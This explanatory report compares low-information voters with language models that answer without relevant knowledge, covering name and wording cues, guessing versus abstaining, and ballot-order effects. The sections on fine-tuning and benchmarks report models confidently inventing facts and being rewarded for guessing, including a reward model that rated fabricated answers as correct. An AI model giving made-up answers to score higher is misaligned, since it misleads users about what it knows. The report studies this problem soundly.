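# What Language Models Fall Back On When They Lack the Relevant Knowledge

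## How do voters and language models answer without knowledge?

A low-information contest is an election in which most voters know little about the candidates beyond what is on the ballot. An example is a school board race with no party labels and two candidates the voter has never heard of. Many people vote in such contests anyway, and political scientists have found that their choices shift with cues on the ballot, such as the order of the names, the gender or ethnicity a name suggests, a familiar name, or a party label if there is one. In 1991 the American political scientist Samuel Popkin used the phrase "low-information signaling" for the cues voters use in place of detailed information. Researchers still disagree about how well these shortcuts serve voters.

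Like a voter, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots) can answer a question without the relevant knowledge. Asked where a minor provincial official of the 1920s was born, it may well name a town even if its training data held nothing about his birthplace. This is a sparse-data question, meaning one whose answer appeared rarely or never in the training data and is not in the prompt (the text the user types in). The model's reply then often depends on a surface cue, which is a feature of the question or the answer options, such as the order of the options or the form of a name, that can influence an answer without knowledge of the case.

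### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model handles text in small pieces, words or parts of words. Given the pieces so far, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps, as Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, set out:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

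Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the training text more likely. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next piece of text, adds it and repeats. The model gives "Florence" a high probability after "Dante was born in" because many training documents mention Dante and Florence together.

A language model does not look up facts in a separate step. The same parameters store Dante's birthplace, Italian grammar and the association between the name Giovanni and Italy. If an unfamiliar name replaces Dante's, some continuation will still be the most likely. The model answers "I don't know" only if training has made that continuation likely enough.

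How well a model retains a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Rare questions might simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped considerably on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model already did badly on them.

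Newer models show the same dependence. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found it in successive training snapshots of OLMo, an open model, and it grew stronger as training went on. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. In their main analysis, of 16 models, model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. They suggest that because a model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens the trace of a fact (the signal), and a larger model has less interference (the noise). The data fit this explanation, but other explanations could produce the same curve.

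Some facts also follow no pattern. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from everyone else's, for example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after its initial training. A model that doesn't know someone's birthplace can still make an informed guess, because names, languages and countries go together.

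Knowledge can seem to be missing when a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without a reasoning step they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 85% of the facts it had stored from the most-read pages, but only 63% of those from the least-read. All of these facts had a Wikipedia page behind them, which a candidate for a village school board usually does not, so a model is more likely to lack facts about such a person than to have stored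 them and be unable to recall them.

### Recall, cue-based answer, guess and abstention

A model can respond to a factual question in four ways. It can recall the answer from a stored fact about the particular person or thing asked about. It can give a cue-based answer, which comes from a surface cue rather than recall, whether or not it is correct. It can guess, giving an answer of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that changes when the question is reworded slightly or asked again. Or it can abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

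These can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted the predictions of older models by what had produced them, and they give three short examples.

The first example is "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may well recall this fact, since Lindgren wrote the Pippi Longstocking books and plenty of text records where she came from. But her name also sounds Swedish, so a model with no information about her could reach the same answer from the name alone. Quite possibly both contribute, since both raise the probability of "Sweden", and we can't tell from the answer how much each contributes.

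No well-known person is named Kye Ji-Su, so a model can't answer a question about this person's citizenship from recall. It answers South Korea because the name has a Korean form. There may be a real Kye Ji-Su who is a South Korean citizen, which would make the answer correct, but it would still be based on a cue.

A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with London, even though Adam Doe is an invented person and has no correct birthplace. In this case, the answer depends more on the phrase than on the name. The words "was born in" appear with London so often in training text that they prompt the city whoever the subject is. The model therefore tends to give the same answer for different unknown names, and this consistency distinguishes the answer from a guess.

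When a model guesses, its answer can vary across attempts. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

The right response to that question, and to the one about Adam Doe, would have been to abstain. Models can do this, but some do it far more often than others. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked six open models about more than 60,000 invented terms, events, works and places, though no invented people. Llama 3.1 8B gave a substantive answer in 7% of cases and Gemma 3 12B in 73%.

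### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

Cue validity is the share of cases in which a cue gives the right answer, out of those in which it suggests any answer. Suppose a test asks for the citizenship of 100 people whose names all have a certain form, and 90 of them are citizens of the same country. The name cue then has a validity of 90%, and a model that knows nothing about these people scores 90% if it names that country every time.

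Now let the model know some of them. If it recalls a share r of the answers and uses a cue of validity v for the rest, and if the people it knows are no more typical than the others, its expected score is

score = r + (1 − r) × v

When v is 0.9, a model with no knowledge of the 100 people in the test scores 90%, a model with knowledge of half of them scores 95%, and a model with knowledge of all of them scores 100%. Knowledge of fifty people therefore raises the score by five points, which luck could also do in a test this short, so accuracy alone cannot show knowledge. Nearly all the evidence is in the ten exceptions, which the model with no knowledge gets wrong and the model with full knowledge gets right.

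*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, an early language model from Google, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Given the second answer, BERT was probably going by the names in both cases, so its correct answer about Marais is weak evidence that it knew his native language.

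Guessing from names could pass for knowledge in the tests researchers then used. Petroni and colleagues had counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". By that measure, BERT had done about as well as a database that software had extracted from text. Poerner and colleagues removed the questions where the name gave the answer away, either because it contained the answer (the Fiat Multipla, made by Fiat) or because BERT associated part of a person's name with the right language, country or city. BERT's score fell from 29.2% on the full set to 20.2% on the remaining questions.

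Most of BERT's loss must come from the missing name cues rather than from the remaining questions being harder. The study also included a version of BERT that received, in place of the spelled-out name, a numerical summary of the person or thing learned from Wikipedia. That version went from 29.1% to 28.2% on the same two sets of questions, and harder questions should have hurt it too.

Real names are often less informative than the one in the 90-in-100 example. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) had models predict a person's nationality from the name alone, with 99 nationalities to choose from. Picking at random would be right about 1% of the time. A simple classifier that uses letter patterns and stores no biographies was right 48% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right about 76% of the time. Its 28-point lead could come from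 better knowledge of naming customs or from recall of some of the people on the list, and the accuracy figures fit either explanation.

### How far the comparison with voters goes

Voters and language models are comparable when both make a definite choice without any facts about the person in question. Each then relies on whatever features are available. These may be informative, like a party label, which usually carries some information about a candidate's positions, or worthless, like a name's place in an alphabetical list.

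A ballot choice has no answer key, however. Whether Lindgren was born in Sweden is a matter of record, while a vote expresses a preference. The nearest substitute is a standard that the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk proposed in 1997, under which a vote is "correct" if the voter would have made the same choice with full information. Applying it means estimating what somebody would have wanted in a situation that never arose. One can count the validity of a cue for birthplaces, but for votes one can only estimate it. (A model that has to say which of two candidates is better is in the voter's position here, and has no key either.)

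Voters can also skip a contest, which political scientists call roll-off. In *How Voting Is Like Taking an SAT Test*, Wattenberg, Salvanto and McAllister (2000) ask why millions of Americans vote but leave part of the ballot blank. Even in the presidential contest, more than 2% of voters cast no valid vote, according to Knack and Kropf (2003) in *Roll-off at the top of the ballot*. That figure includes both deliberate skipping and votes lost to confusing ballots and equipment.

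The option to abstain affects how much voters and models appear to rely on cues. If the least informed voters skip a school board race, the votes cast will understate how much cues would have swayed the whole electorate. Models are mostly pushed to answer, because common tests give no credit for "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues point out. An experiment that requires an answer every time may show models relying on cues that they would seldom use if they could decline.

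The reasons for following a cue differ as well. A voter could look up the candidates, but that takes an evening and one vote rarely decides a contest, so it can be sensible not to. A model saves no effort by following a cue. Korean-looking names often appear with South Korea in its training text, and its probabilities reflect that pattern whether or not it has also learned the relevant fact. A remedy that works on voters may therefore do nothing for a model. A closer race gives voters a reason to read about the candidates, but telling a model that a question is important doesn't add any facts to its parameters.

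Extra computation helps a model mainly with facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues found that models built for step-by-step reasoning, when they reasoned before answering, recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

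## What decides whether a model abstains, guesses or gives a default answer?

When a model cannot recall a fact, its response depends on its size and training, how the user words the question, and whether the name in the question is familiar. It also depends on the tests that developers use to compare models, because most of them give more credit for guessing than for saying "I don't know".

### From repetition to plausible falsehoods

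Older and smaller language models often failed obviously, by repeating themselves. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied how this changed as models improved. They asked models to complete lists with more items than exist. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. A model that has named all five can stop, change the subject, repeat a colour or add a false one.

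In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share the same training data, the small models mostly repeated items. The larger ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct items, but they also made more things up. A single model shifted the same way over the course of its training. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, had the same effect on most models.

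Ivgi and colleagues place degenerate text between repetition and falsehood. Such text varies a fixed pattern or rephrases earlier statements, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter. The comparison of model sizes did not count it separately, so the evidence for its place in the order comes mainly from single long outputs, where the order is reversed. A model writing about an obscure person tends to start with correct facts, then make false claims, and finally reuse its own sentences.

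The models did no better when the subject itself was fictitious. A model should abstain when asked to list manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist the researchers had invented, but the Pythia models never abstained on such questions. Made-up items rose from about 15% of answers in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

To test whether asking for 25 items forced these errors, the researchers also removed the number from the original prompts. Larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than small ones (9.7 on average against 16.4) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9). Nearly all instruction-tuned models produced more falsehoods when told to list only facts they were sure of.

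Unlike the other models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject, although the share of false items among the items it gave stayed almost the same. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Llama 3 70B's behavior already suggests that training can make a model stop before it invents something.

### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar questions

After training a model on a large body of text, developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of questions paired with the answers they want. Some of these questions are about things the model doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that these unfamiliar examples determine how the model later answers unfamiliar questions.

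On a familiar example, the model can reduce its training error by connecting the question with what it has stored. On an unfamiliar one it has nothing to connect, but it can still reduce the error by learning which answers usually go with such questions. The researchers call the result a "blind guess". It is the one distribution of answers P that gives the lowest total error over all the unfamiliar examples, whatever each question asks:

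P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the training answer to example i, and L is the loss, which measures how badly P predicts that answer. In this report's terms, the blind guess is a default answer or a mix of several.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had given the correct option a low probability before fine-tuning. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to all questions were split evenly among the four letters. In the other, only the answers to familiar questions were split this way, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

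Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, while the second moved towards splitting the probability equally between B and C.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 unfamiliar questions, 50 with the answer B and 50 with the answer C, and the loss on each is −ln of the probability the model gave to the right letter. If it gives each of the four letters 25%, its loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 per question. If it gives B and C 50% each, its loss is about 0.69, the lowest it can reach without knowledge of the individual questions. Training therefore pushes the model towards B and C.

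This model will almost always be wrong on unfamiliar questions whose answer is A. But if the four letters are equally common as correct answers on a test, it will still score 25% on the unfamiliar questions, the same as random choice, so the default can't be detected from the overall score.

The default can also be to abstain. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the researchers drew 12 answers per question from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar each question was. They labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the resulting model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its tendency to abstain did not depend on whether the subject was familiar. Examples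 of abstention teach a model when to abstain only if developers attach them to questions that this model can't answer.

Kang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives points for them. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. In one version abstaining also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. A random choice among four options earns on average

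0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

That is better than −3 but worse than 0. The two versions differed only in the points for abstaining, but on unfamiliar questions the model from the first version increasingly guessed, while the model from the second increasingly abstained.

Where there is no answer key, developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to award the points. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct by default, so a language model trained on its ratings could earn points for making things up.

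These experiments used one small model and narrow sets of questions. Companies fine-tune commercial chatbots on far more varied material. Outsiders usually can't inspect that material, so they can't predict a chatbot's defaults in the same way.

### Default answers from the wording alone

Initial training can also produce a default that depends on the wording of the question, as when a model gives London as the birthplace of the invented Adam Doe. In this effect, called prompt bias, the answer comes mostly from the words that express the relation (here "was born in") rather than from the subject.

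In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao and colleagues (2021) hid the subject of the sentence as well as the answer. BERT-style models still made predictions similar to the ones they made when the subject was visible. Much of what looked like knowledge about particular people and places therefore came from the sentence around the name.

Prompt bias decides the answer unless the name provides enough evidence to outweigh it. Suppose "was born in" alone makes London ten times as likely as Seoul. If a Korean-looking name such as Kye Ji-Su shifts the odds fifty-fold in favour of Seoul, Seoul becomes five times as likely as London. The name Adam Doe points to neither city, so London remains the more likely answer.

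This kind of default depends on the wording, so the model may name a different city when the question is rephrased, which makes the default look like a guess. To tell the two apart, a tester has to keep the wording fixed and change only the name.

### How a familiar name can prevent abstention

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and reported it in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state (a long list of numbers) into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

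The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones, and the same features showed this pattern in all four categories. One feature for unknown subjects was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while one for known subjects was active for Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

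Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. The model declined almost every time when they turned up the unknown-name feature, and far less than usual when they removed it. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts, as it did about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player the model normally declined to answer about. The changes had similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

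The features affect recall as well as refusals. Some parts of the model normally attend to a name earlier in the text and extract facts connected with it. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, these parts attended less to the name, even when it was famous.

They had found the features in a version of Gemma without fine-tuning, yet the same features controlled when the fine-tuned chat version declined to answer. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to say "I don't know" in response to a signal that was already there. That would also explain why Kang and colleagues could teach abstention with well-placed labels but not with scattered ones, since only the well-placed labels match the signal.

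*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead the model to decline to answer are on by default, and features for a known name suppress them. The model can therefore give a wrong answer when it recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that recognising Karpathy's name had suppressed the tendency to decline, although the model could not recall one of his papers.

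This suggests that models may be most likely to give false answers about people they have only partial knowledge of. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so when asked a question in it, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence. The Gemma experiments don't settle this, because Ferrando and colleagues left out subjects between known and unknown, where a familiar name is most likely to be paired with a missing fact.

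### Why most tests reward guessing

Developers can train a model to abstain more, but this will lower its score on most tests, which is the central argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so a model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will score about three points on average, while one that answers "I don't know" every time will score zero.

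Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row, right answers minus wrong answers, was added for this report.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is two points ahead of the newer model on accuracy alone, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It answered an extra 51% of the questions, and if the two models know roughly the same facts, those extra answers raised its accuracy by only two points.

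The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

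Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the established tests, not just in special tests of honesty, because developers compete on the established ones. Of the ten they examined, nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fairly good answer containing falsehoods.

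Deducting points for wrong answers would discourage wild guesses but still reward answers based on a good cue. If the form of a name indicates the right country in 90% of cases, the chance of being right is above the 75% threshold even when the model knows nothing about the person.

The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from tests. The reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues provides some evidence that points affect behaviour, but those points were part of the training. A public test influences a model less directly, through what developers train for and release, and developers can choose to accept a lower score. OpenAI did so with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half the questions and was two percentage points less accurate than the older model.

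*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about scoring and adds that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Reward models learn this preference, so better tests alone would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

### How often current models guess

Models released in late 2026 differ enormously in how often they answer when they should abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

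wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the correct one. With high reasoning effort, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. At maximum effort, it was 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

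The same formula gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini on the SimpleQA figures above. The questions are different, so these figures are only a rough guide to progress. More recently, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two OpenAI models on an earlier version of AA-Omniscience and found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

The share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right is not a measure of how much it knows, and a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% right and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got 22% of the questions wrong. That is about two thirds of the questions it didn't get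 right, a higher rate than Astra's. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon knew less than Fable 5.1 but had a higher net score because it abstained more.

Artificial Analysis calls these wrong answers hallucinations, but they can come from an unlucky guess, a misleading cue, a default or a false statement in the training data. The rate therefore measures how often a model fails to abstain, but not what it relies on when it answers.

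At least one prominent ranking now gives credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest would earn 11 points, 6 for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. If it guessed on the rest instead and got a tenth of them right, it would earn 6.4 points, all for accuracy.

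For a model that otherwise abstains on those 40%, one more guess raises its expected score only if it has more than about a 56% chance of being right. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that makes up another 10% of the index, still counts only correct answers, so any guess there is worth making.

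## Does the order of the options decide the choice?

When voters or models must choose without the relevant knowledge, the order of the options is a cue that is almost always available. A position effect is the change in how often people or models choose an option because of its place in the list. Being listed first on a ballot usually adds between zero and four percentage points to a candidate's vote share, and it adds the most in contests voters know little about. Order also affects language models' choices, but they don't consistently favour the first option, and most recent models show only small effects.

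### Rotated ballots in Ohio

In 1992 the three largest counties in Ohio rotated the names on their ballots. One precinct (a small voting district) listed the candidates in alphabetical order, the next had the same list with the first name moved to the end, and so on. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, compared each candidate's results across these versions. Order made a statistically reliable difference in 57 of 118 races (48%), compared with the six or so expected by chance alone.

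Nearly all of these effects favoured the top of the list. In the two-candidate races where being listed first reliably helped, candidates did 2.7 percentage points better on average when listed first than when listed second. If a fixed share of voters choose whichever name comes first and everyone else ignores the order, the gain equals that share, or about 27 voters in 1,000. If the other voters were evenly split and every ballot had the same order, the candidate listed first would win by 2.7 points.

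This average leaves out the races without a reliable effect, so it overstates the typical gain. In the other two-candidate races, three quarters of the differences still favoured first place, by 1.1 points on average.

Order mattered more where voters had less information. The effect was 1.3 points larger in races without party labels than in races with them. It was also larger in races that the main local newspapers had covered less and in races that more voters had skipped. But order mattered less near the end of a long ballot than near the beginning, even though voters should be tired by then. Miller and Krosnick suggest that tired voters may have chosen at random instead of taking the first name.

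Four of the 118 races would have had a different winner if the county had used only one of the possible orders.

### California's alphabet lottery

Of the 24 earlier studies that Miller and Krosnick reviewed, 18 only checked whether candidates near the top did better, without comparing different orders of the same names. On an alphabetical ballot, Adams may beat Young because Adams is listed first or because voters like names from early in the alphabet. On a ballot that puts incumbents first, the top candidate has other advantages too. If the order is random, popular candidates are no more likely than others to come first, so any consistent advantage for the first name must come from its position.

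California used to put incumbents first in most statewide elections. In 1975 its Supreme Court ruled in *Gould v. Grubb* that both this practice and alphabetical order were unconstitutional. Since then, officials have drawn the 26 letters from a container before each election to set the alphabet for that ballot. The new alphabet applies to every letter of a surname, so whether Campbell comes before Carlson depends on whether M or R was drawn first. The draw comes after the deadline for candidates to register, so nobody can decide to run because of a good position. In statewide races, the random order applies to the first of 80 districts, and the top name then moves to the bottom in each following district.

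Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from being listed first rather than in any other position.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
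| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, Ho and Imai found no detectable effect of ballot order for Democrats and Republicans, though the margin of error is about one percentage point, so a small effect is possible. Minor-party candidates gained between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. That is a lot for a candidate like the Libertarian Harry Browne, who won 0.4% of California's presidential vote in 2000.

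In a primary, candidates compete for one party's nomination, so voters can't use party labels to tell them apart. Democrats and Republicans gained about two percentage points in these races from being listed first on the ballot. In 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first may have been larger than the winner's margin.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of three points for nonpartisan races, while its introduction reports two. Both fit the results table, which lists 1.95 points for general elections and 3.44 for primaries. The 1.95 figure combines independents who ran for partisan offices, who gained almost nothing, with candidates for state superintendent of education, who gained 4.0 points. Superintendent was the only nonpartisan office in the data, so the study can't show whether the missing party labels or the obscurity of the office made the difference.

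### Why some earlier estimates were too high

Krosnick, Miller and Tichy reported in 2003 that, in California in 2000, George W. Bush did more than nine points better where his name came first on the ballot than where it came last. Ho and Imai reanalysed this result and found two main problems.

California draws one candidate order per election and rotates it from district to district. With seven presidential candidates, Bush was listed first in every seventh district, and those districts had more registered Republicans than the ones where he was listed last. Voters registered before they saw a ballot, so the order cannot have influenced registration, yet Republican registration varied with Bush's ballot position in almost the same way as his vote did. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other places instead of only the last, his gain fell to about one point, which could easily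 be chance. Reliable estimates for major candidates therefore need many elections, each with its own draw.

The other problem is multiple testing. The earlier study tested each of the seven candidates separately. If order had no effect at all and each independent test had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Small differences rarely pass such a test, so results that pass by luck tend to be large. A researcher who highlights them will overstate the effect. Once Ho and Imai corrected for the number of tests, Bush's gain was no longer significant, even with the earlier study's statistical method.

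These criticisms weaken the Ohio study much less, because it found nearly ten times as many reliable effects as chance would produce and compared over a thousand precincts in each county. The two studies' results for major-party candidates still differ. In Franklin County, which includes Columbus, both major-party candidates for the US Senate did two to three points better when listed first than when listed last. The other two counties showed no reliable effect for either candidate. Exit polls suggest that voters around Columbus had less formal education, and Miller and Krosnick think this is the most likely reason for the larger effects there.

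### Mayors and school superintendents

Local elections have many more obscure offices. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, used California's ballot-order lottery to study about 23,000 local contests between 1996 and 2023, with more than 85,000 candidates. Candidates listed first gained 1.51 points on average.

The gain depended strongly on the office. It was near zero for mayors, 1.3 points for city councils, 1.9 points for school boards, and about 4 points for school superintendents and public finance officers. It tended to be smaller for offices that people searched for more often on Google.

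These contests are officially nonpartisan, so missing party labels can't explain why order matters for a superintendent and not for a mayor. Voters probably know more about mayoral candidates, or make more effort to find out. A single draw covers all the regular local contests on a given date, so the data contain far fewer than 23,000 independent lotteries, and the study's margins of error may be somewhat too narrow.

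Other researchers have found mixed results. In an overview updated in October 2026, the MIT Election Lab describes a study of New York City's 1998 Democratic primary in which candidates did better in almost 90% of contests when they were listed first. It also cites an analysis of California's 1998 general election by Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen, in which being listed last helped candidates as often as being listed first.

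### Why first place helps

Voters might stop at the first acceptable name. The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for taking the first option that is good enough, which people do especially when a mistake would do them little harm.

Miller and Krosnick also consider an explanation based on memory. People considering an option usually look for reasons to choose it, and they get tired as they go down a list. They therefore think of more reasons to choose the early names, which produces a primacy effect, an advantage for the first option. If voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, they think of more reasons against the early names, which produces a recency effect, an advantage for the last option.

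Ho and Imai explain the effect by the cost of attention. In their model, a voter considers the next candidate only if

p × b > c

where b is how much better that candidate might be, p is the chance that a single vote decides the election, and c is the effort of considering one more candidate. Because p is tiny, even a small effort can be too much. The model predicts larger effects in longer lists and for obscure offices, where learning anything about a candidate takes more work. It leaves no room for an advantage in last place.

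Firoozi and Carney found an advantage for the candidate listed last, but only in races with five or more candidates. In those races, being listed first added 1.4 points and being listed last added 0.6, on top of a slight decline from each position to the next. With three or four candidates, being listed last brought no reliable gain. The effort that attention requires fits the differences between offices well, but it can't be the whole explanation.

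The same study has evidence that some voters choose the first candidate who looks qualified. California ballots list each candidate's occupation. In elections for school boards and superintendents, educators gained 3.0 points from being listed first, while other candidates gained 1.7. In city council elections, people who already worked for the city gained 2.8 points and others gained 1.0. Across all offices, candidates who described themselves as business people gained only 0.6 points. If voters simply took the first name, every candidate would gain equally from being listed first, so at least some voters must also be looking at the occupation.

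Voters can also treat the order as information. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, studied judicial elections in North Carolina. In 2016 the presidential race at the top of the ballot had party labels and listed the Republican first. A state Supreme Court race further down had no labels, and a random draw had put the Democrat, Michael Morgan, first. Morgan won 52 of the 76 counties that Donald Trump carried. In five other judicial races on the same ballot, which had labels, the Republicans won at least 87% of Trump's counties.

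The researchers compared 13 judicial races without party labels, six of which listed the parties in the opposite order from the presidential race. They estimate that this mismatch led 12% of Democratic partisans and 15% of Republican partisans to vote for the other party's candidate by mistake. Because there were so few races, the estimates are uncertain by about seven or eight points either way. The effect disappeared in races with party labels.

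If this explanation is right, these voters assumed that the parties would appear in the same order all the way down the ballot and used that order to fill in the missing labels, with no preference for first place. That cue gives the right answer only when the orders match.

### Position and label in language models

Multiple-choice exams show a similar effect. Miller and Krosnick cite studies in which students got more questions right when the correct answer came first in the list. Researchers often test language models with the same kind of question. The first option is usually labeled A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter A.

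If a model knows nothing about two candidates, Lee and Park, but tends to choose the letter A, it will pick whoever is labeled A, even if the list starts with B. A model that tends to choose the first position will pick the first name, whatever its letter. To tell these two tendencies apart, a tester has to change the order and the letters independently. Zheng and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) and attributed most of the bias in models of that time to the letters. The models gave some letters a higher probability, whatever option they labeled.

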